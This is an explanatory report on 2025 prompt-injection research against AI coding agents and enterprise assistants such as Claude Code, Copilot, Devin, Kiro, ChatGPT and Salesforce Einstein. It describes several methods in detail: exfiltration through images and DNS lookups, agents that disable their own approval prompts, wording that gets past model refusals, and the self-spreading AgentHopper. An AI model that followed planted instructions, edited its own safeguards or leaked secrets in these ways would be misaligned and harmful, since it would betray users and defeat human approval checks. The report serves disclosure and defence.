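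Rehberger advised Codex users to allow only the exact domains they need. For ChatGPT, he asked OpenAI to shorten its list of allowed domains, publish it, and let business customers set their own.

### Images inside diagrams

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, can draw diagrams from short text descriptions written in Mermaid notation. Rehberger found that a diagram could include an image from any website, and that Cursor fetched the image as soon as it drew the diagram. This was the same image leak, in a feature the developers may not have thought of as displaying web content. *Cursor IDE* describes two demonstrations, one that stole secret keys from a project and one that stole the notes Cursor had stored about its user. The diagram simply appeared, so the user had no chance to notice the long address containing the data before Cursor fetched the image.

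Cursor's developers resolved the report in a week and released the fix three weeks later, in version 1.3. But in October 2025 a second CVE entry, GCVE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025), described an image leak through Mermaid diagrams in versions 1.6 and below. Either the first fix missed a case or a later change undid it.

Assessments of the severity of such a leak also differ. Rehberger grouped it with other "high severity" leaks of this kind, while MITRE's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025) rates it 4.4 out of 10, or medium. In that score, the assessors treated the impact on confidentiality as high, but the attack as difficult and dependent on high privileges. Rehberger's demonstration, however, only required a developer to ask Cursor to explain a file from someone else.

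Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, displayed ordinary Markdown images from any website. *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* describes how a demonstration Rehberger had written long before also worked on Amp. Sourcegraph fixed the leak quickly after he reported it in June.

### How a network lookup carries data

Claude Code runs on the developer's own computer. In mid-2025 it read files in the current project without asking, but it normally asked before running a command. Its allow-list exempted some commands, including ping, nslookup, host and dig. Ping checks whether another computer responds, and the other three look up the numerical address behind a domain name. They probably looked safe because none of them deletes files or installs programs.

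The allow-list left a gap because a lookup can itself send data out. To find the address for a name such as shop.example.com, a computer sends a query through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. Unless a server along the way already has the answer, the query reaches a server controlled by the owner of example.com. The owner can log the whole name, including the part before "example.com", which can be any text that fits. If an agent puts a password there and looks up the full name, the owner receives the password, even if no computer has that name.

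Rehberger described an attack on Claude Code that used a file with instructions planted in it. When Claude Code analysed the file, it found a secret key elsewhere in the project and sent the key to his server inside a lookup. No approval prompt appeared because every step used either the file-reading tool or a command on the allow-list. Claude refused his first requests but complied once he made their aim less obvious.

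Rehberger proposed taking the four commands off the list, so that Claude Code would have to ask before using them. He reported the flaw on 26 May 2025. Anthropic rated it 7.1 out of 10, or high, and had fixed it in version 1.0.4 by 6 June. Most users received the update automatically. The official description, GCVE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), blames an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands", which suggests that Anthropic did what Rehberger had proposed. The entry appeared in mid-August, five days after his post and more than two months after the fix.

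The approval prompt is a hard boundary, but the developer makes the final decision and has to realise that a request to ping an unfamiliar hostname could leak a password.

Amazon Q had the same flaw. AWS's developers had labeled commands in its code as read-only, mutating or destructive, and Amazon Q ran the read-only ones without asking. In *Amazon Q Developer*, Rehberger reported that ping and dig were labeled read-only. Neither command changes anything on the developer's machine, but both can send data elsewhere, a risk that AWS's categories did not cover.

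He made the same point about Google's coding tool Antigravity in *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. As a possible compromise, he suggested running read-only tools automatically and asking for approval before running tools marked as destructive or connected to the outside world. He warned that even read-only tools could leak data.

Even a strict network barrier can miss DNS lookups. Claude runs code in an environment that sends web traffic through a proxy that blocks unapproved destinations. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox* reported that the computer looked up domain names before the proxy applied its restrictions. A lookup can carry only a little data, but a password or secret key is short enough to fit.

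Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) reports a similar problem with pre-approved commands. On three agent platforms, the company bypassed approval prompts by giving an approved command unexpected options. It could not name the products, so outsiders cannot check whether Rehberger tested the same ones, but it said the pattern was common in its own work.

### Agents that could visit any address

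Devin, OpenHands and Jules could contact almost any website, so an attacker could get data out of them without finding a flaw in an allow-list. Cognition gave Devin its own computer in the cloud, with a command line, a web browser and unrestricted internet access. Users could also store passwords and access keys for Devin to use. In *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, Rehberger got those secrets out through the command line, the browser and images in the chat window. In one test, Devin read a GitHub issue and then pasted access keys for Jira and Slack, two workplace services, into a stranger's web page.

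Devin's programming ability helped the attacker. When Devin's first attempts to send the data failed with errors, it corrected the command by itself. In another test, it wrote a short program to encode the data to fit in a web address.

Cognition appeared to have closed one route by switching off Slack's link previews for Devin's messages. But data hidden in a link as invisible characters still leaked if someone clicked the link. Rehberger had earlier used this technique against Microsoft 365 Copilot.

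According to Willison, OpenHands, an open-source agent similar to Devin, leaked access tokens through its browser and displayed images from outside sites. Google's Jules could send data to any address through its tool for reading web pages. It also loaded outside images and had what Rehberger, quoted by Willison, called "unrestricted outbound Internet connectivity".

Closing one leak in agents like these achieves little while the others stay open. Rehberger recommended that Cognition block outgoing connections by default and require the user's approval for sensitive actions through a separate channel. A confirmation inside the chat would not be enough, because the model would have to trigger it.

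### How the vendors responded

Rehberger reported in *Amp Code* that Sourcegraph fixed the first Amp flaw within a few days. He also praised Anthropic and Cursor for their speed. AWS took 13 days to fix the most serious Amazon Q flaw, which let an attacker run any command.

AWS was less willing to tell its customers. Rehberger struggled at first to find anywhere to report the flaws, because AWS's AI products were outside the scope of its programme on HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports. AWS then asked him to wait four weeks while it arranged a CVE number and a joint disclosure. The day before he published, it decided that the attack "first requires system compromise" and did not warrant a CVE number (described in another of his posts, *Amazon Q Developer*). He did not understand the reasoning, because his attack started with a developer asking about a file.

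Seven weeks later, AWS changed its mind about informing customers. Its October bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), listed the fixed versions and thanked Rehberger and others, but described the attacks as harder to carry out and less damaging than he had. According to AWS, the lookup leak could expose "metadata" once a developer accepted a suggestion from the agent. In Rehberger's demonstration, the developer only asked Amazon Q to explain a file, and it sent out the contents of a file of secrets. Rehberger's account is more convincing because he published the steps and screenshots and AWS itself said the commands had run without confirmation.

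Invisible text raised a different problem, because model makers and application makers could each leave the other to remove it. Rehberger wrote in a second post titled *Amp Code* that OpenAI removed the invisible characters before they reached its models. Anthropic and Google did not, so companies that built on Claude or Gemini had to remove the characters themselves. Sourcegraph did so for Amp. *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* reported that Google's own product Jules was still vulnerable, although Google had known of the problem for over a year.

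Cognition acknowledged Rehberger's report on Devin within days, then left his questions about a fix unanswered for more than 120 days. OpenAI did not answer several questions about the ChatGPT leak in the month before he published.

### Would the missing fixes have spoiled the tools?

Halfway through the series, Willison had the impression that vendors had mostly left flaws unfixed when fixing them would make a tool much less useful. This fits part of the evidence on Devin, OpenHands and Jules. Customers use these agents to work unattended, and the agents need to download software, read documentation and run code, so requiring approval for every command would defeat much of their purpose. By comparison, Claude Code loses little usefulness if it has to ask before running ping.

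AWS's fix for Kiro also supports Willison. Kiro could rewrite its own security settings, and AWS responded by requiring approval for this in Supervised mode. In its bulletin, AWS listed Autopilot mode as affected too but promised no such check for it. The OpenHands team wrote in *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* that developers have "a fairly high appetite for risk in the name of productivity". They compared the danger to running an installation script from the internet, which many programmers do without reading the script.

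But all five unfixed products also had flaws that were fairly easy to fix. ChatGPT would still be useful if it refused images from rented storage. OpenAI could have replaced azure.com in the Codex list with the specific addresses developers need, though this would have required some maintenance. Devin, OpenHands and Jules all displayed images from any website, a flaw that Sourcegraph had quickly fixed in Amp. Cognition might reasonably have seen little point in blocking images while Devin's browser stayed open. OpenAI had less excuse with ChatGPT, where the address check existed specifically to stop this leak.

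Even the larger fixes may be less disruptive than vendors fear. Codex does much the same work as Devin, but by default it connects to the internet only during setup, when it installs the software it needs. AWS accepted some inconvenience when it made Amazon Q ask before running find and grep, two commands programmers use constantly to search files.

Willison's explanation therefore accounts for open internet access and unattended commands, but not for the trusted-site lists, images and invisible text. Slow or dismissive handling of reports explains those better. OpenAI, for example, rejected the Codex report on the day it arrived. Rehberger later offered a broader explanation in the abstract of his talk, Wiz's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2026), arguing that vendors keep reintroducing these flaws because they have come to accept a known danger as normal. The repeated leaks are consistent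 with that, though they could also come from new teams repeating earlier mistakes.

### One researcher's choice of products

Rehberger chose the products himself, and 12 of the 15 are coding tools. He wrote that every coding agent he reviewed had vulnerabilities, which is strong evidence that such flaws were common in coding agents in mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about customer-service bots or email assistants, which have different tools and users. Rehberger paid for a month of Devin and may have examined it more closely, which could explain why Devin has three posts and Claude Code has one.

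*Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) was more systematic, testing six popular coding agents, including Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot, in the same two stages. The researchers first extracted the agents' hidden instructions, then used what they had learned to plant instructions in the descriptions and results of tools. They ran commands on major products this way. The common procedure makes the results easier to compare, although the researchers also adapted their attacks to each target.

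Rehberger did not systematically report failed attempts, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from the series. He mentioned failures only in passing. Attacks on Devin often worked on the first try once it had reached a hostile website. In *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, he noted that invisible instructions were less reliable than visible ones. A single success proves that a product lets a command run without approval, because that part of the flaw is in ordinary software and works the same way every time, but it does not show how often the model would follow the planted instructions.

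## August 2025: how injected text led to control of the machine

A leak exposes only the data that an agent can read. In at least ten posts in the Month of AI Bugs, Rehberger went further and ran his own commands or programs on the machine where the agent worked. This lets an attacker read every file there, install malware, and use stored passwords to reach other computers.

### The AI kill chain

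Rehberger calls the pattern behind these attacks the AI kill chain. Willison wrote that his own "lethal trifecta" had inspired it. The chain has three stages:

1. **Prompt injection.** The agent reads text that an attacker has planted, for instance in a web page or a GitHub issue.
2. **Confused deputy.** The agent uses the permissions its user gave it to do what the attacker wants. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for any program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.
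3. **Automatic tool invocation.** The surrounding software carries out the agent's tool call without asking anyone.

Unlike the trifecta, the chain covers harms beyond data theft. Vendors can make the first two stages less likely by training the model or scanning incoming text, but neither measure is guaranteed to work. The third stage happens in ordinary software, where an approval prompt can stop a tool call every time. Willison stressed the word "automatic" for this reason, but warned that attackers can sometimes get around the approval prompt.

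The fixes vendors described worked at the third stage. After AWS repaired Amazon Q, for example, the model could still read and follow planted text, but the software now needed the developer's approval before running the file-search command that Rehberger had used to start other programs.

### Agents that could change their own permissions

GitHub Copilot's agent mode wrote files in the project folder without asking the developer. It saved each change to disk immediately, whereas many other editors show the proposed change first. Copilot also read some of its own settings from that folder, including one that turned off every approval prompt. Microsoft considered this setting experimental but included it in the standard version. The agent could therefore turn off the prompts itself and then do anything else without approval.

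In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Rehberger planted instructions in a source file and then asked Copilot about the file. Copilot changed its approval setting, which took effect immediately, and ran a command that opened the calculator. He used the same flaw to take remote control of the computer. Each part of the software worked as intended, but its designers had made the mistake of keeping the approval rules where the agent could edit them.

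Amp and Kiro had the same flaw in slightly different forms.

| | GitHub Copilot | Amp | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the permission settings | Project folder | User's private folder | Project folder |
| Why the agent could edit them | It wrote to the project without approval | It could also write outside the project without approval | It wrote files without approval |
| What the edit did | Switched off all approval prompts | Approved more commands or added an outside tool | Approved all commands or added an outside tool |
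| Time from report to fix | 44 days | A few days | 17 days, by AWS's dates |

Amp and Kiro let an agent use outside tools, which are separate programs that give it new functions. Both started a newly listed tool as soon as the agent saved the settings file, so an attacker who could add an entry to that file could run a program immediately.

In Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, Rehberger advised AWS to move Kiro's list of approved commands to the user's private folder. Most agents can write only inside the project, so this would normally prevent them from changing the list. Amp already kept its settings in the user's private folder, but according to Embrace The Red, Amp could write there too. Moving the settings helps only if the software also blocks the agent from writing to the new location.

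Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and the researcher Ari Marzuk independently reported the same flaw in Copilot, and Microsoft told Rehberger that it was already tracking the problem. The developers of another coding agent, Roo Code (2025), had disclosed a similar flaw in early July. It affected only users who had chosen to let the agent write files without approval, while Copilot's users were at risk without making that choice.

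In an assessment dated the day after Microsoft's fix, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated the Copilot flaw's technical impact as "total" but recorded no known exploitation (MITRE, *CVE-2025-53773*, 2025). Rehberger considered the Amazon Q flaw, which has no CVE number, equally harmful. Embrace The Red reported that the Amazon Q extension had been downloaded over a million times.

### Why the flaw came back

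After some of Rehberger's reports, vendors began to require approval before an agent changed its own settings. This interrupts the third stage, but only if the vendor has identified every file that can grant permissions or start a program. Rehberger had pointed Microsoft to several such files, including one that lists tasks for the editor to run. In a November 2025 post collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* page, Marzuk announced that he had bypassed the Copilot fix and that Microsoft had recently released a repair under a second number, CVE-2025-64660.

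Kiro had two more similar flaws in 2026. In June, AWS warned in *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) that planted instructions could make Kiro write to files that run commands when a developer opens a folder. In July, the security companies Intezer (2026) and Kodem Security showed that hidden text on a web page could make Kiro rewrite its list of outside tools, the same kind of file that Rehberger had used a year earlier. Kiro then started the attacker's program, and it didn't ask for approval for either step. AWS has since released a fix, according to Smith's *AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution*.

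AWS also changed how it described the attacker. In its October 2025 bulletin, AWS said the flaw Rehberger found in Kiro "requires local system access to inject instructions." Rehberger had argued that anyone who controlled text Kiro read could exploit it remotely. In June 2026, AWS wrote that "remote unauthenticated actors" might exploit the later flaw, which is much closer to his account.

The security company Cymulate found flaws in coding tools from several major vendors. Cymulate's *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* listed edits to sensitive settings files as one of two main types of flaw. These files included the code editor's own settings, so protecting only the agent's files would not be enough.

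Many developers run two agents on the same project, and one can change the other's settings. In Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, Rehberger made Copilot add a malicious tool to Claude Code's settings, and the tool ran when the developer next used Claude Code. Microsoft did not consider the issue severe enough to fix immediately. Willison (2025) commented that sensibly designed agents had protected their own settings, but that running several agents made the attack possible again.

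Rehberger suggested that agents should at least ask the user before writing to any hidden file or folder, where many programs keep their settings. This would cover other vendors' agents without a list of each one's files. Users would get more approval requests in ordinary work, though far fewer than if agents asked about every edit.

### Three posts on Devin

Devin had no approval step for an attacker to remove. For the first of his three posts, Rehberger used his $500 month of access to test whether a GitHub issue could give him control of Devin's cloud computer. The issue mentioned a support tool that might help with the problem and linked to his website. Devin followed the link, downloaded the file and tried to run it, but the operating system blocked it because it lacked the necessary permission. Devin added the permission itself and tried again, which gave Rehberger remote control (Embrace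 The Red).

In early tests, Devin soon stopped the program, but Rehberger found that this offered little protection because an attacker could copy secrets within a few milliseconds of the connection opening. The attack also worked when a user assigned the task through Slack, where nobody was watching Devin's screen.

The second post covered the leaks of passwords and access keys. In the third, Rehberger used a tool that makes a program on Devin's computer reachable from the internet. Cognition provided it so that users could try websites Devin had built. Rehberger's instructions made Devin start a web server that shared Devin's files, open the server to the public, and send him the address (Embrace The Red). The tool's description included an instruction to make sure that any program the model opened did not use other services on the machine. Rehberger found no software that enforced this,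 so the precaution depended on the model following the instruction.

Rehberger had to split this attack across two web pages to get past Devin's refusals. The split version worked consistently, according to the slides for his December 2025 talk, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025).

The separate approval step that Rehberger recommended to Cognition would interrupt the third stage of the kill chain. For the first stage, he suggested a monitor to look for planted instructions when Devin opened an unfamiliar site. He also wanted Cognition to warn customers against connecting Devin to a company network. *Devin Agent Security Risks*, a later risk rating by Adversa AI, reported that Devin in its default configuration still ran code and handled secrets without approval for each action.

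Rehberger contrasted Devin with Claude Code, whose developers started with a few functions that required human approval and added more over time. He preferred that approach, although he had found a flaw in Claude Code too. The comparison is slightly unfair to Cognition, because Devin runs on a separate cloud computer and Claude Code runs on the user's own. An attacker who controls Devin gets whatever the customer has stored there, which may be less than a developer keeps on a laptop.

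### OpenHands, Jules and Manus

Rehberger attacked OpenHands with the same web page he had used against Anthropic's Computer Use in October 2024, changing only the program it offered. The user's request only told the agent to load the page, but OpenHands downloaded the program and ran it, as Rehberger reported in Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*. He then tried a version of ClickFix, a scam in which a website persuades people to copy and run commands, and it worked on the first attempt.

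All-Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, advises people who install the agent themselves to run it in a container, which separates it from the rest of the computer and keeps an attacker away from the user's other files. Code and passwords inside the container remain exposed, and the agent can send them out unless the user also restricts its network connections. The container did not stop the image leak, because the user's own computer requests the images.

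The company took 17 days to acknowledge Rehberger's report of 13 March 2025. It did not reply when he wrote in June that the 90-day deadline had passed, and he published in August, 150 days after the report.

Google's Jules proposed a plan at the start of a session and waited for the user's approval, but if the user did nothing, it approved the plan itself. Rehberger saw the waiting time increase from 20 seconds to 120. In Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent*, he planted instructions in a GitHub issue. Jules added the resulting steps to its plan, approved the plan automatically, and downloaded the malware. A user who read the plan in time might have stopped the attack, but Jules did not propose a new plan for tasks added later in the conversation, so the user had no plan to review for those tasks.

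Manus, a general-purpose agent from the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect, used a cloud computer running a code editor that people could open in a web browser. The editor's password was in a file on the same machine. Rehberger put instructions in a PDF and asked Manus to summarise it. Manus exposed the editor to the internet, then sent the editor's address and password in a request to his website (Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*). He could then log in and control the machine.

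Because the attack needed both steps, Butterfly Effect could have stopped it in several places. Manus could ask the user before opening a program to the internet or contacting an unfamiliar site. Rehberger thought the most obvious practical defence was to accept connections only from network addresses the customer had chosen, which would have made the stolen password useless to him. He reported the flaws on 1 June 2025 through ordinary customer support, the only contact he could find. The Manus team discussed them with him but did not clearly commit to any particular fix.

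### AgentHopper and spread between agents

For a few weeks in summer 2025, Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and Kiro all had flaws that let an attacker run any program by planting text. Rehberger built AgentHopper, the last demonstration in the series, to see whether a single text could exploit all four and spread like a computer virus.

Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* describes one set of instructions with a separate part for each agent. The first agent reads the instructions and downloads a program, which looks for other code projects on the computer. The program adds the instructions to those projects and uploads them to GitHub. When another developer downloads one of the projects and asks a vulnerable agent about it, the process repeats. The second developer does not have to run the code and may use a different vendor's agent.

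The spread also required the infected computer to hold keys that could upload code without a passphrase, and GitHub to accept a forced change to the project. Rehberger therefore recommended passphrases and branch protection, a GitHub setting that can block such changes. The next developer's agent also had to have one of the four flaws and follow the instructions.

Rehberger tested AgentHopper on his own projects, with a safety switch that prompted him before each infection. He published only after the vendors had fixed all four flaws. The demonstration shows that an attack can pass between different vendors' agents, but it does not measure how far or how fast one would spread among real developers. He wrote much of the program by describing what he wanted to Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, so building such a virus may not take much skill. In his December slides, he added that such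 a virus could spread without any user action where companies run coding agents automatically on new code.

AgentHopper does not fit neatly into a three-stage chain, because the attack continues after it takes control of the first machine. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, including Schneier (2026), argued that prompt injection has developed into multi-step attacks that resemble malware. A summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) lists seven steps, including gaining extra permissions, remaining on the system and moving to other systems. Copilot's edit to its own settings would be an example of gaining extra permissions, and AgentHopper's spread to other developers an example of moving to other systems.

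Brodt and his co-authors advise defenders to assume that the injection will succeed and to block the later steps. In Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, Rehberger similarly recommended treating agents as potential malicious insiders.

### Has the industry grown used to insecure design?

In his paper *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), Rehberger argued that AI companies increasingly treat insecure design as normal and shift responsibility for it to users. He criticised them for relying on the model's output as a security control, isolating agents poorly, and leaving out human approval. The paper describes more than two dozen vulnerabilities as "previously unknown", a slight overstatement because Elad Beber had already reported the flaw in Anthropic's filesystem server and Microsoft already knew of the one in Copilot.

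Rehberger calls this process the "normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work is associated with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In Willison's summary, organisations that ignore safety rules without suffering consequences make the habit part of their culture. Willison also worried that people might not take prompt injection seriously until it caused a well-publicised financial loss.

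Some vendors responded to reports by pointing to their warnings. According to Rehberger's slides, Anthropic closed his report on Computer Use because its disclaimer already covered the risk. After OpenAI closed his Codex report, he concluded that users and developers were carrying the burden (Embrace The Red).

Warnings and user controls can still be legitimate safeguards. A developer working on a disposable project with no secrets may reasonably let an agent run without interruption. In its October 2025 bulletin, AWS told customers to choose controls that suited their environments, under its shared responsibility model. GitHub also defends approval prompts. Its researcher Michael Stepankin found that even Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant model he tested, could be reliably tricked. He concluded in The Stack that people still need to monitor what models do.

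The Copilot, Amp and Kiro cases support Stepankin's view that approval prompts are needed, but also show that a prompt protects users only if the agent cannot switch it off. These users had not accepted the risk, because the agent could remove the prompts without telling them. The vendors accepted that this was their problem and fixed it. With Jules, Google treated a user's silence as approval. That silence is hard to defend as a user's choice when the product's appeal is that people can leave it to work alone.

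Isolation worked better, because Devin, Jules and Manus ran on separate cloud computers and Rehberger's attacks did not reach the user's laptop. But a coding agent needs the customer's code and often some passwords, and a separate machine does not protect those if the agent can contact any website. Codex had a stronger design, combining isolation with an internet connection that was off by default. Users who switched the connection on with OpenAI's ready-made list did so by choice, but few could have known about the gap in that list.

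The speed of some fixes counts against Rehberger's broader claim about normalization. Sourcegraph repaired Amp in days, and AWS and Microsoft repaired Kiro and Copilot in weeks, which does not suggest that they considered the flaws normal. The claim fits Devin and OpenHands better, since their makers left serious reports unresolved for months. Kiro's later flaws also support it, because AWS had already dealt with the same kind of mistake in the same product. But normalization concerns how people inside a company come to see a risk, and outside researchers can see only the products and the companies' replies. A company might also repeat a mistake because its developers missed a file or worked too quickly.

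Newer models may make the first two stages of the kill chain harder. Willison (2026) described a public challenge in which about 2,000 people tried to extract a secret from an assistant by emailing it. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had instructions never to reveal secrets or change its own files because of an email. All 6,000 attempts failed. This is good evidence that the model resisted that kind of attack. Some of Rehberger's 2025 instructions would probably fail against it too. But the participants could use only email and sought a single secret, whereas a coding agent also reads web pages, source files and the output of other tools. The AWS and Intezer reports on Kiro, from the same summer, show that agents with newer models still needed software to protect their settings.

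## August 2025: AgentFlayer and the conference talks on enterprise assistants

An enterprise assistant can do serious damage without running a program on anyone's computer, because companies connect it to their email, shared files and customer records. On 6 August 2025, while Rehberger was publishing his daily posts, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of Zenity gave a Black Hat talk in Las Vegas on attacks against six products. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, called the attacks AgentFlayer.

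Zenity had already published a report on Microsoft's Copilot Studio on 7 July as part of "A Copilot Studio Story", according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025). Zenity later retitled the report to match the AgentFlayer campaign. The posts on the other products appeared in the first half of August.

### From a shared document to a stolen key

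ChatGPT has a feature called Connectors, which lets it search a user's accounts with other services, such as Google Drive. Zenity used it to steal API keys, the secret codes that programs use to log in to online services. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker hides instructions in an ordinary-looking document, in tiny white text, and gets the document to the victim.
2. The victim asks ChatGPT to summarise it.
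3. ChatGPT follows the hidden instructions and searches the victim's Google Drive for keys, using access the victim had already granted.
4. ChatGPT writes an image address that contains the keys. The chat window requests the image, which sends the keys to the attacker.

The last step failed at first because OpenAI's address check rejected the researchers' server. They got past the check by using an image hosted in rented Azure storage, as Rehberger had.

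Zenity's descriptions of the attack's first step differ. In its technical post, the victim uploads the document to ChatGPT. In *Pwn the Enterprise*, Bargury wrote that the attacker needs only the victim's email address, which is enough to share a file through Google Drive. People can avoid uploading documents from strangers, but they have less control over what others share with them. Zenity called the attack zero-click, although the user still has to ask ChatGPT about the file.

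Bargury also showed that planted memories could make ChatGPT recommend a malicious software library when the user later asked for code. In a companion post, Zenity described leaks of whole conversations. Some of these leaks required the user to click a link.

OpenAI paid a bounty of $1,111. Bargury listed the flaw as fixed, but explained that he meant the injection his team had used no longer worked. Blocking that injection is a much weaker fix than removing rented storage from the list of trusted sites.

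### The six products

The table combines Bargury's summary with Zenity's posts and the vendors' replies. "No" in the fifth column means the victim only had to use the assistant normally.

| Product | Entry point | Access abused | Demonstrated result | Extra click or action by the victim? | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Shared or uploaded document | Google Drive, stored memories | Stolen keys, harmful advice in later chats | No | Blocked the injection, paid $1,111 |
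| Copilot Studio | Email to the agent's inbox | Customer database, outgoing email | Customer records emailed to the attacker | No, the agent runs without a user | Blocked the injection in 62 days, paid $8,000 |
| Salesforce Einstein | Public web form or support email | Permission to edit customer contacts | Changed email addresses for all contacts | No | Closed the report, later said it had fixed the flaw |
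| Cursor with Jira | Support email that becomes a ticket | Files on the developer's computer | Stolen key | No, if the agent runs tools without approval | Called it a known issue |
| Gemini | Email or calendar invitation | Answers about the user's email and calendar | Phishing link, attacker's bank details | Yes | Closed the report, later announced new defences |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email or calendar invitation | Answers about the user's email and calendar | Phishing link | Yes | Closed the report |

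The attacks on Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot repeated the bad-advice attacks that Bargury had shown in 2024. Zenity also listed Teams messages and shared documents as ways to reach Copilot.

Google told reporters that it had recently deployed layered defences that "fix this type of issue", according to SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*. Google gave no test results and said that attackers rarely used prompt injection outside research. But Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kilger, said in a press release from Zenity (2025) that attackers were "already exploiting these systems in production", though he gave no example.

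### Attacks through customer records

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep customer records. Its assistant, Einstein, had an unusual defence against prompt injection. Most agents read the result of each tool call before deciding what to do next, but when Einstein looked up records, the software displayed them directly without the model reading them. An instruction planted in a record should therefore have had no effect.

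But the records stayed in the conversation, and the model read them if the user asked a follow-up question. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* describes how an attacker could exploit this by planting an instruction that took effect only when the user raised a particular subject. Zenity credited Rehberger's earlier work on delayed tool calls for the idea.

An attacker could plant the instruction without an account, because many companies let customers open a support case through a web form or by email, and Salesforce stores each case in the company's database. Bargury's team used search engine queries to find hundreds of these forms. The model had access only to each case's subject line, which was limited to 255 characters, so the researchers split their instructions across four cases. Einstein displayed only the first three records in its results, so an employee might never see the planted ones.

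In the demonstration, an employee asked Einstein for the open cases and then asked what the first one was about. Einstein replaced the email address of every customer contact with one the researchers had chosen. Bargury warned that an attacker could use this to route a company's messages to its customers through the attacker's server. The attack required Einstein to have a function for editing contacts, which it lacks by default but an administrator can add with two clicks.

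Zenity and Salesforce disagreed about the fix. Zenity told SecurityWeek that vendors had marked every flaw outside ChatGPT and Copilot Studio as "won't fix". But in the reply that Bargury published, Salesforce said its engineers were working on the flaw and that it did not give dates. Salesforce then told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the flaw on 11 July. On 14 August Zenity Labs published *Prompt Mines*, which states that the attack still worked. Zenity may have written this before the fix, or Salesforce may have blocked only one version of the attack.

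Zenity attacked Cursor in a similar way. Many companies automatically copy customers' emails from a support service such as Zendesk into Jira, a program for tracking work. Zenity's Marina Simakov planted instructions in a Jira ticket and asked Cursor for help with the ticket. She had turned on auto-run mode, in which Cursor uses tools without asking for approval. Zenity reported that Cursor refused to look for API keys at first, but found and sent out a secret token after she reworded the ticket to avoid mentioning keys.

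Simakov then tried to steal passwords stored outside the project. Cursor had a setting to protect external files, but it did not prevent the agent from reading them. Cursor refused several attempts before one worked. No data left the computer because Simakov had turned off auto-run as a precaution, so Cursor needed her approval to send the passwords. She wrote that with auto-run on, Cursor would have sent them automatically.

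Cursor could send data out in a web request or a ticket comment. Some companies copy ticket comments back to their support service, so an attacker might receive the stolen key as a reply to his support request. In *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, Willison called this a classic lethal trifecta attack. Cursor's developers replied within three days that outside tools connected to untrusted data were a serious risk. They advised users to review such tools before installing them and to hide sensitive files from the agent.

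### What enterprise assistants shared with coding tools

Several of these flaws also appeared in the Month of AI Bugs: trust in rented storage, tools that ran without approval, and models that refused direct requests but accepted disguised ones.

The use of shared business records was newer, though it resembles Rehberger's use of GitHub issues. Anyone can file an issue on a public project, but a developer usually has to point an agent at that issue. A support case goes into a company's private database and stays there until an employee asks a question that brings it up. The attacker does not have to choose a victim or know who works at the company.

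The damage can also spread to people who never use the assistant. After the attack on Einstein, any employee who looked up a customer would find the wrong email address. As with the false bank details in 2024, blocking data from leaving would not prevent this.

Copilot Studio agents posed a further problem because they can run in the background whenever an email arrives, whereas coding agents usually have a developer who can answer an approval prompt.

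### The attack on a copy of McKinsey's agent

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents without programming. In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with the tool. The agent read customers' emails, looked up their past dealings with the firm, and forwarded each request to a suitable consultant. Zenity built a simplified copy of the agent and connected it to a Salesforce database.

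The researchers first emailed the copy, telling it to list its tools and the files it consulted, and it emailed back both lists. They then used the file names to ask for the files' contents. The copy sent a file that matched customers to support staff, followed by dozens of customer records, which was as many as would fit in one email. Zenity estimated that an agent could leak about 100 rows of a file at a time.

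Sharbat blamed the lack of checks inside the agent. In SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025), he said that filters often examine what enters and leaves the agent, but "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools."

Zenity advised companies to specify which email addresses can trigger an agent. This would work for an agent that serves employees, but a customer service inbox has to accept email from people the company does not know.

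The press release exaggerated the result by claiming that an agent Microsoft had showcased "was shown to leak entire CRM databases". In its technical posts, Zenity described attacking only its own copy of the agent. The copy had the same basic design as McKinsey's agent, so the demonstration is good evidence that the design was unsafe. It does not show whether McKinsey had added other protections.

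### What the count of 3,000 agents measured

Bargury also said that his team at Zenity had used a tool called powerpwn to find more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. He gave no details of the scan in his summary, such as how many agents the team had questioned or how many had answered.

The press release gave a lower number but described it more strongly, saying that over 3,000 agents "can reveal their internal tools". If Zenity got a list of tools from each agent, the count is the number that disclosed details of their own setup. But Zenity may have only located the agents and assumed they would behave like its copy, in which case the count is the number that were reachable.

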